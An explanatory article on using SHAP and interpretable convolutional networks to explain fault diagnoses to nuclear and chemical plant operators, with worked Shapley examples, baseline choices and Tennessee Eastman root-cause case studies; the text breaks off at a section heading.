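# Explaining Neural-Network Diagnoses to Plant Operators: SHAP and Interpretable Convolutional Networks

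## Why would an operator need reasons from a diagnostic classifier?

Fault diagnosis means deciding, from instrument readings, what has gone wrong in a machine or plant. In a nuclear or chemical plent, this is the job of the control-room operator, who also chooses the response. Since at least the early 1990s, engineers have tried to hand part of this work to neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Such a network acts as a classifier, assigning sensor readings to one of a fixed list of plant conditions. It outputs the name of a fault and a number but gives no reasons, and the operator still has to decide whether to act on the diagnosis.

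Researchers have tried to supply the missing reasons in two ways. Some score how much each sensor contributed to a diagnosis after the network has made it, most often with SHAP, a family of methods that divides credit using a rule from game theory. Others design the network so that a person can directly interpret part of its computation. How much either approach can help depends on what the operator is doing when the diagnosis arrives.

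### A steam generator tube leak

A pressurized water reactor has two separate water circuits. Primary water runs through the core at roughly 155 times atmospheric pressure and transfers its heat through thousands of thin tubes in the steam generators. Water in the secondary circuit, at about half that pressure, boils on the other side of the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube cracks, primary water leaks into the secondary circuit, carrying some radioactivity.

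If the crack is small, the earliest sign is likely to be an alarm from a radiation monitor on the steam side. In the primary circuit, the control system partly hides the loss. As the water level begins to fall, the charging pumps add more water, so the level barely moves and the clue is a slightly higher charging flow than usual. A leak in the charging line or a relief valve that does not quite close can also raise the charging flow. Radioactivity on the steam side points to the tubes instead, but radiation monitors sometimes fail.

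The operator now has to pick an abnormal operating procedure, the written response to a particular plant fault. Each procedure lists its entry conditions, which are the symptoms that justify using it. In *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, Shin, Kang and colleagues describe a matching task in which the operator compares the alarms and symptoms with those in the procedures, chooses one event, and follows the steps for it. For a tube leak, those steps include finding out which steam generator is leaking and how fast. If the leak exceeds the pumps' capacity, the reactor shuts down and the crew moves to emergency procedures.

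Matching symptoms to the right procedure is hard because there are so many of both. The APR1400, a South Korean reactor design, has 82 abnormal operating procedures, according to *A convolutional neural network model for abnormality diagnosis* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2021). Each contains several sub-procedures for different causes, many of which call for different corrective actions. Operators therefore have to distinguish between hundreds of possible events, many with overlapping symptoms, using thousands of plant parameters. Full accidents are easier to identify because they come in fewer types and have more specific symptoms. A few dozen key readings are often enough to identify an accident, whereas abnormal events require over a thousand, according to Lee and colleagues.

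Operators also have little time to decide. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, warn that choosing a procedure late or choosing the wrong one can turn an abnormal situation into an emergency. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a panel light suggested it had closed. The operators misread the plant's condition and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

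### What the classifier computes

A classifier takes in readings from a single moment or a short stretch of time. Lee and colleagues used 1,004 parameters from an APR1400 training simulator, read once a second. They gave the network each parameter's present value and its change over the previous five seconds, arranged in two 32-by-32 grids, like the colour channels of a small image. The network returned eleven scores, one for normal operation and one for each of ten abnormal events, including the steam generator tube leak.

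Theirs was a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters over its input and combines what they detect. A filter is a little grid of weights. At each position the network multiplies every weight by the reading beneath it and adds up the products:

output(*m*, *n*) = Σ*ₐ* Σ*ᵦ* filter(*a*, *b*) × input(*m* + *a*, *n* + *b*)

For example, a one-dimensional filter with weights (1, 0, −1), moved along five successive pressure readings of 100, 100, 100, 98 and 95, outputs 0, 2 and 5. It responds to a fall in pressure, and more strongly to a faster one. The network then sets negative outputs to zero, so the filter ignores rises. A pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small block. After two rounds of these steps, Lee and colleagues' network used weights to combine the remaining values into one raw score per plant condition.

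Training sets the filters by adjusting all the weights, a few hundred thousand in a network of this size, until the scores fit the labelled examples. Anyone can inspect the arithmetic at every step, but no single weight has a meaning that an operator would recognise.

A last function, softmax, turns the raw scores *x* into shares that add up to one:

share of condition *i* = exp(*xᵢ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*xⱼ*)

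Softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent, and so do scores of −8, −9 and −10. A diagnosis based on readings that resemble nothing in training can therefore look as certain as one based on a textbook tube leak.

### High scores on simulated faults

Abnormal events are rare in real plants, so most of these classifiers learn from simulators, which can produce as many faults as a researcher wants. Lee and colleagues ran 300 scenarios for each condition, varying how severe the fault was and how quickly it developed. On held-out samples, their network identified 99.3 percent of the tube-leak cases and never labelled another condition as a tube leak. Most of its few errors were faults labelled as normal operation.

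Operators need reasons even with results this good, partly because the test was easy. Lee and colleagues describe holding out a tenth of the samples, not a tenth of the scenarios, so some test samples may be only one second apart from training samples in the same simulated run. The training runs also lasted only 30 seconds. When the researchers tested the network on three-minute runs, it did well on the faults they show, but between about 50 and 75 seconds into a normal run it confused the normal state with a reactor coolant pump fault. A classifier that runs once a second makes 86,400 diagnoses a day, nearly all of them on a healthy plant, so even a very low rate of false alarms would keep an operator busy.

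Operators also need reasons because of problems that arise outside the simulator. Cho and Lee list three obstacles to using AI diagnosis in the field: unpredictable behaviour on unfamiliar events, sensitivity to faulty instruments, and differences between simulator data and plant data. Any of these could affect the diagnosis of the tube leak.

Lee and colleagues' network could identify only ten events, on a plant with 82 procedures, and it had no "don't know" output. Given an eleventh event, or two at once, it would still distribute its scores among those ten. Lee and colleagues suggest scoring each condition separately and reporting "don't know" when no score passes a threshold. A drifting radiation monitor might also bias the network toward diagnosing a tube leak that does not exist. And if the simulated plant reacts to a leak differently from the real one, the network may have learned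 a pattern that exists only in the simulator, which high accuracy on simulated test data would not reveal.

Researchers compare diagnostic methods on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with a standard list of faults. *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (Jiang and Zavala, 2021) describes the plant as a reactor, condenser, compressor, separator and stripper that together make two products from four reactants. The process has 52 variables, of which 41 are process measurements and 11 are settings that the control system can change. Of its 20 faults, 15 have a stated cause, such as a sticking cooling-water valve or a slow drift in the reaction kinetics. The causes of the other five are unspecified.

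Jiang and Zavala trained a convolutional network on windows of 60 readings per variable, taken three minutes apart, so each diagnosis used three hours of data. It reached 75.6 percent accuracy, compared with about 5 percent for random guessing among 20 faults. It had particular trouble with two disturbances in the temperature of one feed and with a sticking condenser valve, because these faults hardly change the average or the spread of the readings. The process is useful for studying explanations because it comes with a list of causes. When a method attributes a fault to a sensor, a researcher can compare that result with the disturbance the simulation introduced. In a working plant, engineers may need days to establish the cause, and they may never find it.

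### What a reason would have to do

An operator might need reasons when a classifier assigns a 97 percent probability to a tube leak but the radiation monitors show nothing unusual. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, argue that nuclear operators need to understand a diagnosis because they must make an informed decision. Shin and colleagues warn that operators who receive a diagnosis without an explanation may lose track of what the plant is doing or stop trusting the tool altogether.

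When the symptoms are clear, the label is enough of a hint, because the operator can open the tube-leak procedure and check its entry conditions without knowing how the network reached its diagnosis. But that is also when the operator needs the least help. Early in a slow leak, or when two instruments disagree, the entry conditions may not confirm or rule out a leak. It would then be useful to know, for example, that the diagnosis depends on one charging-flow sensor that maintenance staff already distrust.

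A post-hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not designed for people to read. SHAP scores are one example. A model is interpretable by design when some of its parts have a meaning that a person can read, as in a short decision tree. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, find post-hoc methods more common in fault detection and take this as a sign that engineers put performance ahead of interpretability. Post-hoc methods leave the accurate network unchanged, but they add a second calculation, which can have errors of its own.

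An explanation can fail even when the diagnosis is right. Its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on, and its plausibility is how well it fits what a knowledgeable person expects. The two are easy to confuse. If a display highlights the steam-side radiation monitor for a tube leak, operators will find this plausible, but the network may have relied on charging flow and the highlight may be an artefact of the explanation method.

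A faithful explanation can also point to sensors that few operators would look at for the fault in question. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, ten seconds into a fault in the letdown system, which draws water out of the primary circuit, two of the most visible changes were in speed sensors. A network could well use those sensors, and the operator could not tell from the explanation alone whether the changes were a real side effect in the plant or a quirk of the simulator.

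Neither property guarantees better decisions, which must be measured separately in tests with people. Two kinds of error matter in these decisions: overreliance, which is accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting the advice when it is right. An overreliant operator might, for example, follow a wrong diagnosis and search for a charging-line leak while primary water escapes through a steam generator tube.

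If a classifier is right in 90 events out of 100, an operator who accepts every diagnosis makes ten errors, all from overreliance. An operator who would have caught six of those ten wrong diagnoses, but accepts them because the explanations are convincing, trusts the classifier more and makes worse decisions. Explanations improve decisions only if they help operators tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, and a questionnaire about trust cannot measure whether they do.

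### Control rooms in late 2026

No commercial control room appears to routinely use neural-network diagnoses that come with explanations, although plants do not publish everything they run. The closest public case is Cho and Lee's operator display, designed for the control system of a commercial plant. When they presented it in July 2026, they listed evaluation with operators as future work.

PRO-AID, a tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, takes a different approach. It compares live readings with a simulation of normal plant behaviour and uses the mismatches to calculate probabilities for different faults. A language model then explains the result in plain words. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that Argonne tried the system on a test loop for parts of sodium-cooled reactors. The diagnoses come from physics-based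 models rather than a neural classifier, although a neural network writes the explanation.

Document search has spread quickly through US nuclear plants. In August 2026, Atomic Canyon offered its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to plants across the country. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as a way to find information in massive collections of documents. One of its two assistants answers questions from regulations and technical reports, and the other searches records of past operating experience. According to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), most of the 94 US reactors had adopted some AI product by October, but NIVA and its competitor Nuclearn "don't go anywhere near power plant operations." Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, with a pilot targeted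 for late 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026).

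## How does SHAP divide a diagnosis among sensors?

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, gives each sensor a score for a single diagnosis. The score is positive if the sensor's reading raised the classifier's output and negative if it lowered it. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the current readings and the output for baseline readings, such as those of a healthy plant. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the method on a rule for sharing rewards that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953.

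### The Shapley formula

Shapley wanted to pay the members of a team for something they had achieved together. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. How much one employee adds depends on who else is there. A driver, for example, is little use if nobody loads the van. Shapley's solution is to imagine the employees arriving one at a time, note how much the profit changes as each one arrives, and average each employee's change over every possible order of arrival.

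For a classifier, the sensors take the place of the employees, and the output (say, the score for a tube leak) takes the place of the profit. With *d* sensors, the score of sensor *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ*ₛ* [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *S* is a group of sensors that does not include *i*, and the sum runs over all such groups, from the empty group to the group of all the other sensors. The term *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the sensors in *S* are present, so the second bracket is the change in output when sensor *i* joins them. The first bracket is a weight equal to the chance that exactly the sensors in *S* come before *i* when all the sensors are put in random order. In that bracket, |*S*| is the number of sensors in *S*, and the exclamation marks are factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1). With three sensors in total, the weight is 1/3 for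 the empty group, 1/6 for each group of one and 1/3 for the group of two.

### A leak score with three sensors

Suppose a very simple classifier computes its score for a steam generator tube leak as

leak score = 0.5*A* + 0.2*P* + 0.3*AP*

*A* is 1 when radiation on the secondary side is high. *P* is 1 when the water level is falling in the pressurizer, the vessel that controls pressure in the primary circuit. Each is 0 otherwise. The last term adds 0.3 when both are 1. A third sensor, *L*, is a spare level gauge on the pressurizer. The classifier receives its reading but doesn't use it.

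All three sensors now read 1, so the leak score is 1. The baseline is all zeros, which gives a leak score of 0, and every absent sensor takes its baseline value. If *A* is added before *P*, it raises the leak score from 0 to 0.5. If it is added after *P*, it raises the leak score from 0.2 to 1, a rise of 0.8. Each case covers half of the possible orders, so *A*'s score is the average, 0.65. In the same way, *P* adds 0.2 when it comes before *A* and 0.5 when it comes after, so its score is 0.35. *L* never changes the leak score, so its score is 0. The three scores sum to 1, which is the leak score minus the baseline leak score.

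The Shapley formula splits the joint term equally between *A* and *P*. Switching off each sensor in turn and recording how far the leak score falls would be simpler, but it counts the joint term twice, giving 0.8 for *A* and 0.5 for *P*, a total of 1.3. Because SHAP splits the joint term, operators can't use a SHAP score to predict what would happen if a sensor turned out to be wrong. An operator who suspects a false radiation alarm would want to know that the leak score would drop by 0.8 without it, which is more than the SHAP score of 0.65.

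Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per input, only the Shapley formula has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the baseline output add up to the actual output. Missingness means that an absent input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a sensor adds at least as much as before, whichever other sensors are present, its score does not fall. This uniqueness depends on first deciding what *v* means, that is, what the output is when some sensors are absent. Later theorems also set limits on what even exact scores can reveal about a model.

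Lundberg and Lee also checked whether people divide credit in the same way. In one puzzle, three men win a prize that depends on the best quiz score among them. They answer five, four and no questions correctly, and win five dollars. The Shapley split is three dollars, two dollars and nothing. Across two such puzzles, online workers' answers agreed much better with SHAP than with two rival methods. This is some evidence that the split is plausible to people who can see the whole rule, but it doesn't help an operator judge whether SHAP is faithful to a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

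### What stands in for an absent sensor

Lee and colleagues' network needs values for all 1,004 plant parameters, so leaving one out means putting another value in its place. The example used zero. Suppose instead that *L* always moves with *P*, as two gauges on the same vessel should, and that we infer the values of absent sensors from the present ones. If *L* is present and reads 1, the level must be falling, so we also set *P* to 1 even though it is "absent". Any value we can't infer stays at zero.

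| Sensors present | Leak score, absent sensors at zero | Leak score, absent sensors inferred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *A* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *P* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *L* | 0 | 0.2 |
| *A*, *P* | 1 | 1 |
| *A*, *L* | 0.5 | 1 |
| *P*, *L* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *A*, *P*, *L* | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where *L* is present without *P*. With the inferred values, the Shapley formula gives *A* 0.70, *P* 0.15 and *L* 0.15. The spare gauge now gets as much credit as the one the classifier uses, even though changing the spare gauge's reading cannot change the leak score.

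The interventional rule, which some papers call marginal, fills in absent sensors without regard to the present ones. The conditional rule, also called observational, fills them in from what the present ones imply. In their full versions, both average over many possible replacements. The interventional rule takes these from a background set of recorded readings, while the conditional rule uses only readings that could occur alongside the present ones, weighted by how likely they are. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules give the same result only when the inputs are statistically independent. Sensors on the same water and steam circuits are not independent, so the rules give different results for them.

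Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional rule. They treat the classifier as a mechanism whose inputs cause its output. To learn what one input does, you set it by hand and leave the others alone, even if the real plant could not produce that combination. In their two-input version of the problem with *L*, the output copies the first input, and the second input always equals the first. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives the unused second input a score of 0.25, while the interventional rule gives it zero.

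They also tested both rules on linear models, taking each input's true contribution to be its weight times its distance from the average. Interventional scores came much closer to these values. However, the interventional rule computes exactly this product for a linear model, so the test could hardly have favoured the conditional rule. The causal argument is the better reason to accept their conclusion.

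The main objection to the interventional rule is that it feeds the classifier impossible readings, such as a falling level on one gauge and a steady level on its twin. This is harmless in the example because the formula doesn't use *L*. But a neural network trained only on data in which the two gauges agree might produce any output when they disagree, and that output would go into the average. In a plant with a thousand linked parameters, most of the mixtures the rule creates would be impossible in some respect.

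Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then reset each applicant's highest-scored inputs to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when they selected the inputs by interventional scores, so those scores would be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. In another test, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional scores identified more of the 40, because they spread credit to genes that the model did not use but that were closely correlated with genes it did. Spreading credit this way can also mislead. In a model of death risk that did not use body mass index, conditional scores still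 credited the index, because it varies with waist size and other inputs that the model did use.

An operator deciding whether to believe a diagnosis is in a position closer to the loan applicant's. If the main level gauge is drifting, the operator needs to know how much the classifier depends on it. The interventional score of 0.35 shows that dependence more clearly than the conditional score of 0.15, because the conditional method assigns part of the credit to a gauge the classifier ignores. Conditional scores would suit an engineer who wants to know which instruments carry information about a tube leak, regardless of which ones a particular network uses.

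In practice, people often choose between the conditional and interventional rules by which is easier to calculate. The conditional rule is harder because it requires an estimate of how every possible group of sensors predicts the rest, and recorded data rarely contain enough matching cases. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues gives the example of a person 5.879 feet tall. Any dataset will contain few other people, if any, of exactly that height. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule but approximated it by assuming that the inputs are independent, which turns it into the interventional rule. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with the interventional rule in the first place.

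*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses known causal links between inputs to separate a sensor's direct effect on the output from its effect through other sensors. These links are unknown for most datasets, but plant engineers know many of them from the piping and control diagrams. Feedback, such as the charging pumps' response to a falling level, makes the links hard to draw as one-way arrows.

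### What the baseline compares

The baseline determines what the diagnosis is compared with. With a baseline of normal running, such as the all-zero baseline in the example, the scores show how much each sensor contributed to the diagnosis of this fault rather than normal running. But suppose the operator already knows that something is leaking, and is unsure whether it is a steam generator tube or the charging line. A charging-line leak lowers the level without raising the radiation reading, so its readings are *A* = 0, *P* = 1 and *L* = 1. To explain why the network diagnosed a tube leak rather than a charging-line leak, we can use those readings as the baseline. The baseline output is then 0.2, and the remaining 0.8 goes entirely to *A*. The level gauges score zero because they read the same in both cases.

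With a single baseline, SHAP gives no credit to a sensor that reads the same as its baseline value. This is a problem for faults that operators recognise partly by a reading that hasn't changed. For example, a radiation monitor that hasn't risen is good evidence for a charging-line leak over a tube leak, but it scores zero if the baseline is normal running, because its reading is the same.

In *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) show how the choice of reference signals changes the credit each frequency receives. They simulated vibration signals from a machine with two possible faults, each of which adds its own frequency, and explained a diagnosis of the second fault several times, using reference signals from a different condition each time. The first fault's frequency received substantial credit when the reference signals came from that fault, even though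 the diagnosed signal did not contain it, while no frequency received credit when the reference signals came from the second fault.

SHAP can also explain the gap between two faults' raw scores, using the same baseline. Each sensor's Shapley score for the gap is its Shapley score for one fault minus its Shapley score for the other, so this only takes a subtraction. For the operator with two candidate leaks, the result would show which sensors push the diagnosis toward the tube rather than the charging line, compared with normal running.

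An all-zero baseline is common but often arbitrary. The 2022 review by Chen and colleagues describes a linear model with a person's sex among its inputs. Being male scores zero if male is coded as 0 and −10 if it is coded as 1, although the two versions of the model are equivalent. On a raw pressure channel, zero would mean a reactor with no pressure. On a rescaled channel, it usually means the average of the training data, which may not represent a healthy plant either. In Lee and colleagues' training data, for example, about ten readings in eleven come from a plant with a fault.

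An average can also describe a state that never occurs, such as a half-open position for a valve that is always fully open or fully shut. *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that replacing an input with any single fixed value can produce unrealistic data and misleading scores. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rejects a single average baseline for non-linear models and uses a set of reference samples instead. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) notes that scores against a set are simply the average of the scores against each sample. To compare current readings with normal running, an engineer could therefore collect readings from a healthy plant at different power levels and average the scores against them. Each sample is then a state the plant has really been in, although the mixtures of current and reference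 readings may still be impossible.

### KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact formula requires the classifier's output for every possible group of present sensors. Three sensors form eight groups, and each extra sensor doubles the number. The 52 variables of the Tennessee Eastman process form about 4.5 quadrillion groups, so one explanation would take over 140 years at a million evaluations a second. Jiang and Zavala use 60 readings per variable, which makes 3,120 inputs, and the number of groups then has 940 digits. If the method uses a set of reference samples, it must repeat all these evaluations for each one.

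KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, evaluates only some of the groups. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from a list of which sensors are present, and the fitted coefficients are the scores. Each group *S* counts in the fit with the weight

(*d* − 1) / [ *C*(*d*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*d* − |*S*|) ]

where *C*(*d*, |*S*|) is the number of groups of that size. The weights are largest for groups that contain very few sensors or nearly all of them, since these come closest to showing what one sensor does by itself or what the output loses without it. For the empty group and the full group the weight is infinite, which forces the scores to add up correctly. If the fit included every group, it would return the exact Shapley scores.

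KernelSHAP works with any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier. Its standard form follows the interventional rule. It chooses groups at random, so two runs on the same diagnosis give slightly different scores. Chen and colleagues, in their 2022 review, compared sampling methods on three datasets. A refined version of KernelSHAP approached the exact scores fastest on the datasets with 10 and 79 inputs, but other methods were faster on the one with 280. They also warn that sampling can meet the usual stopping test while the order of the inputs could still change. On a control-room display that lists only the top few sensors, such a change could alter which ones the operator sees.

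DeepSHAP is faster because it uses the neural network's structure. It works backwards from the output, dividing each neuron's difference from the baseline among that neuron's inputs. It usually does this with the Rescale rule from DeepLIFT, an earlier method. The rule gives each input a share proportional to its weight times its change from the baseline.

A single neuron shows that this is an approximation. Suppose the neuron outputs 2*A* + *P* − 2, or zero if that is negative. It outputs 1 when *A* and *P* are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input raises the output without the other, so each has an exact Shapley score of 0.5. But as the inputs go from 0 to 1, *A* adds 2 to the sum inside the neuron and *P* adds 1. The Rescale rule therefore gives *A* 0.67 and *P* 0.33, which add up to the correct total of 1 but differ from the exact scores.

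A real network has thousands of neurons, and errors like this can build up or cancel out. DeepSHAP makes the same error every time it explains the same diagnosis against the same reference samples, so repeating the calculation would not reveal this bias, though it would reveal the noise in KernelSHAP. However, DeepSHAP's computation grows only with the size of the network and the number of reference samples, so it is far better suited to explaining diagnoses as they arrive.

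TreeSHAP works on decision trees and on models that combine many of them. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the charging flow is above some value, until it reaches a leaf, an endpoint that holds an output. Only the sensors tested along the path to a leaf affect whether the tree reaches it, so TreeSHAP does not have to try every group of sensors in the plant. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives a worst-case running time proportional to *TLD*², for *T* trees with at most *L* leaves and a depth of *D*. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of five, *TLD*² is 80,000, regardless of the number of sensors.

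One version of TreeSHAP computes interventional scores exactly. Another approximates the conditional rule. When a tree splits on an absent sensor, this version follows both branches and weights them by how many training examples took each. Neither version can explain a convolutional network, so an engineer who wants exact SHAP scores for hundreds of sensors would do best to choose a tree-based classifier.

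### Grouped inputs and vibration signals

Scoring groups of readings instead of single readings reduces the computation, whatever the classifier. If the 60 readings of each Tennessee Eastman variable count as one unit, 3,120 inputs become 52. If the variables are then grouped by the plant's five main pieces of equipment, there are 32 combinations to evaluate, few enough for an exact calculation. The operator would learn, for example, that the evidence came from the condenser's sensors, but not from which ones.

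Grouping can also remove the disagreement over *L*. If *P* and *L* always enter together as one "pressurizer level" unit, the interventional and conditional rules both give 0.65 to *A* and 0.35 to the pair. When the conditional rule scored the two gauges separately, their scores added up to only 0.30. A group's score is therefore not always the sum of its members' scores, so engineers should choose the groups before they calculate.

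Inputs from pumps, compressors and other rotating machines need a different kind of grouping. A classifier for these machines often takes a raw vibration signal of a few thousand samples, and a score for each sample shows only when something happened. A damaged bearing produces a series of small impacts, each of which makes the machine ring. Engineers recognise the damage by the pitch of the ringing, called the carrier frequency, and the rate at which the impacts repeat, called the modulation frequency.

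*CS-SHAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores pairs of carrier and modulation frequencies. It converts the signal into a map with carrier frequency on one axis and modulation frequency on the other, and keeps the timing information (the phase) needed to reverse the conversion. It then attaches the reverse conversion to the front of the trained network. SHAP can now change parts of the map while the network still receives an ordinary vibration signal, so the network doesn't need retraining.

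A test of the method used simulated signals with deliberately chosen frequencies. One component appeared in every condition, and each of two faults had a component of its own. The method assigned no credit to the shared component. For each fault, it assigned positive credit to that fault's own component and to the absence of the other fault's component.

On recordings from a bearing test rig, two different faults both made the machine ring at about 3.3 kHz. Scores for carrier frequency alone were both positive and negative at that frequency for the same fault. CS-SHAP separated the two faults by how often the impacts repeated. An engineer can check such a result independently because a bearing's geometry and speed determine the impact rate, which is 162 per second for inner-ring damage in this bearing. However, the researchers compared CS-SHAP with other methods by reading the score maps,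 without a numerical measure. The method would add little for slow signals such as tank temperatures, which have no ringing to analyse.

SHAP is even slower on two-frequency maps, which have thousands of cells. SHEP, from the study that varied the reference signals, needs fewer evaluations. It merges neighbouring cells into patches and tests each patch only twice, once by removing it from the full signal and once by adding it alone to the reference signal. The patch's score is the average of the two effects. The number of evaluations then grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of doubling with each added patch.

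In the leak example, SHEP gives *A* exactly the right score, 0.65, by averaging 0.8 and 0.5. Its scores are exact whenever inputs interact only in pairs. If a diagnosis requires three signs together and any two alone have no effect, each sign should score 1/3, but SHEP gives each 1/2. The scores then add up to 1.5 times the output they are supposed to divide.

Chen and colleagues found that SHEP's scores were nonetheless close to SHAP's on bearing and gearbox recordings, with a similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. Their SHAP scores were estimates based on five random orders of arrival, so the test does not measure how far SHEP is from the exact values. SHEP took 130 seconds per signal and the SHAP estimate took 657 when the two-frequency map was divided into 912 patches. With 65 larger patches, they took 3.4 and 51 seconds. Even 3.4 seconds is too slow to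 keep up with a classifier that issues a new diagnosis every second, but an operator investigating a single alarm could easily wait that long.

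## Do the sensors SHAP ranks highest point to the real fault?

A high SHAP score means that a sensor's reading helped produce the diagnosis. Some researchers also treat the highest-scored sensor as the root cause of the fault, which can mislead an operator because instruments measure only some of the things that go wrong in a plant. Suppose a chemical reactor heats up because its cooling water arrives too warm. SHAP scores only the classifier's inputs, such as the reactor's thermometer reading, which reflects a symptom. If no instrument measures the temperature of the incoming water, the cause cannot appear in the ranking.

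### Stripper temperature and reactor temperature

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *An Order-Invariant and Interpretable Hierarchical Dilated Convolution Neural Network*, defined the root cause of a fault as the sensor with the highest average SHAP score. They tested this rule on the Tennessee Eastman process.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph belong together, but the order of sensors in a table of plant data is arbitrary, and a small convolutional filter combines only rows that are close to each other. Li and colleagues therefore sorted 22 sensors into two groups of 11 with similar readings. They also used dilated filters, which skip every other row and column, so a filter with three rows of weights spans five sensors. The network filters each group separately, joins the results and filters them again.

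Each diagnosis used 12 minutes of readings. The network had to recognise normal running and ten of the 21 faults in this version of the dataset. Its average accuracy was 96.4 percent, compared with 91.3 percent for an ordinary convolutional network. When the researchers placed related sensors far apart, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 85.8 percent, while theirs fell only to 96.0 percent.

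Li and colleagues then used DeepSHAP to explain two of the ten faults. Variable 18, the stripper temperature, scored highest for Fault 10, and variable 9, the reactor temperature, scored highest for Fault 11. Both matched what they call the "true root-cause features", which they took from earlier work. Picking one of the 22 sensors at random for each fault would have a 1 in 484 chance of getting both right, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

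But the simulation disturbs two other temperatures. Fault 10 randomly varies the temperature of feed C, and Fault 11 randomly varies the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor. Neither is among the process's 52 variables. Feed C enters at the stripper, and *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes how its varying temperature makes the stripper temperature fluctuate throughout the run. The plant measures the temperature of the reactor's cooling water only at the outlet.

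The "root causes" are therefore the nearest measured symptoms. Finding them is useful, but the diagnosis already identifies the cause more exactly, since "Fault 11" means the temperature of the incoming cooling water is varying. An operator who mistook the reactor temperature for the root cause might look for trouble inside the reactor instead of in the water supply. A method that finds root causes would be most valuable for a fault that is not on the classifier's list, but Li and colleagues did not test such a fault.

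They also report that high stripper temperatures favoured a diagnosis of Fault 10 and low reactor temperatures favoured Fault 11, and they advise watching for a drop in reactor temperature. But a random disturbance should push the temperature both up and down. They collected the training data for each fault in a single simulated 48-hour run, so the one-sided pattern may come from that particular run.

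Fault 3, a small step in the temperature of feed D, would have been a more revealing test than Faults 10 and 11. *Explainability* (Agarwal, Tamer and Budman, 2021) excluded it, along with Faults 9 and 15, because several earlier studies had found these three faults unobservable or hard to diagnose. Li and colleagues' network recognised Fault 3 every time, and SHAP scores might have shown whether it had found a real symptom that other methods miss or a quirk of the simulated data. Li and colleagues chose Faults 10 and 11 because their root-cause features are "proven and widely used". An attention network tested on the same two faults has the same limitation.

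### How control loops move the symptoms

Automatic control makes it harder to work back from symptoms to causes. The Tennessee Eastman reactor runs at about 120°C, and its cooling water leaves at about 95°C. Suppose the water normally enters at 35°C and the supply suddenly warms to 40°C. Each litre then warms by 55 degrees instead of 60, so the flow has to rise by about 9 percent to remove the same heat. The reactor temperature rises briefly, the controller opens the cooling valve further, and the temperature returns to 120°C. The main lasting sign of the fault is the valve's new position.

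*MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) describes this compensation for Fault 4, a step change in the water temperature that varies randomly in Fault 11. Fault 4 was not among the ten faults Li and colleagues used. They also gave their network no valve positions, so it could not have used this sign, and SHAP could not have scored it.

Symptoms also change with time. Fault 5 is a step change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. According to *Distributed dynamic modeling*, the flow of that water increases and the separator, the next vessel along, heats up, but the control loops bring the separator's temperature back to normal in about ten hours. An explanation from the first hour could reasonably highlight the separator temperature. A day later, that reading would be normal, although the cooling water would still be at the wrong temperature.

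A control loop can even move a symptom to a different pipe. Fault 1 changes the ratio of reactants A and C in stream 4. Agarwal and colleagues scored the inputs of their network with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the layers to the inputs. They singled out two variables for this fault. One is variable 1, the flow of A in stream 1, probably because the control system adjusts this flow to compensate for the wrong mixture in stream 4. An operator who inspected stream 1 would find its valve working correctly.

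In the tube-leak example, too, a classifier may rely heavily on charging flow, although nothing is wrong with the charging pumps.

### Different rankings for one network

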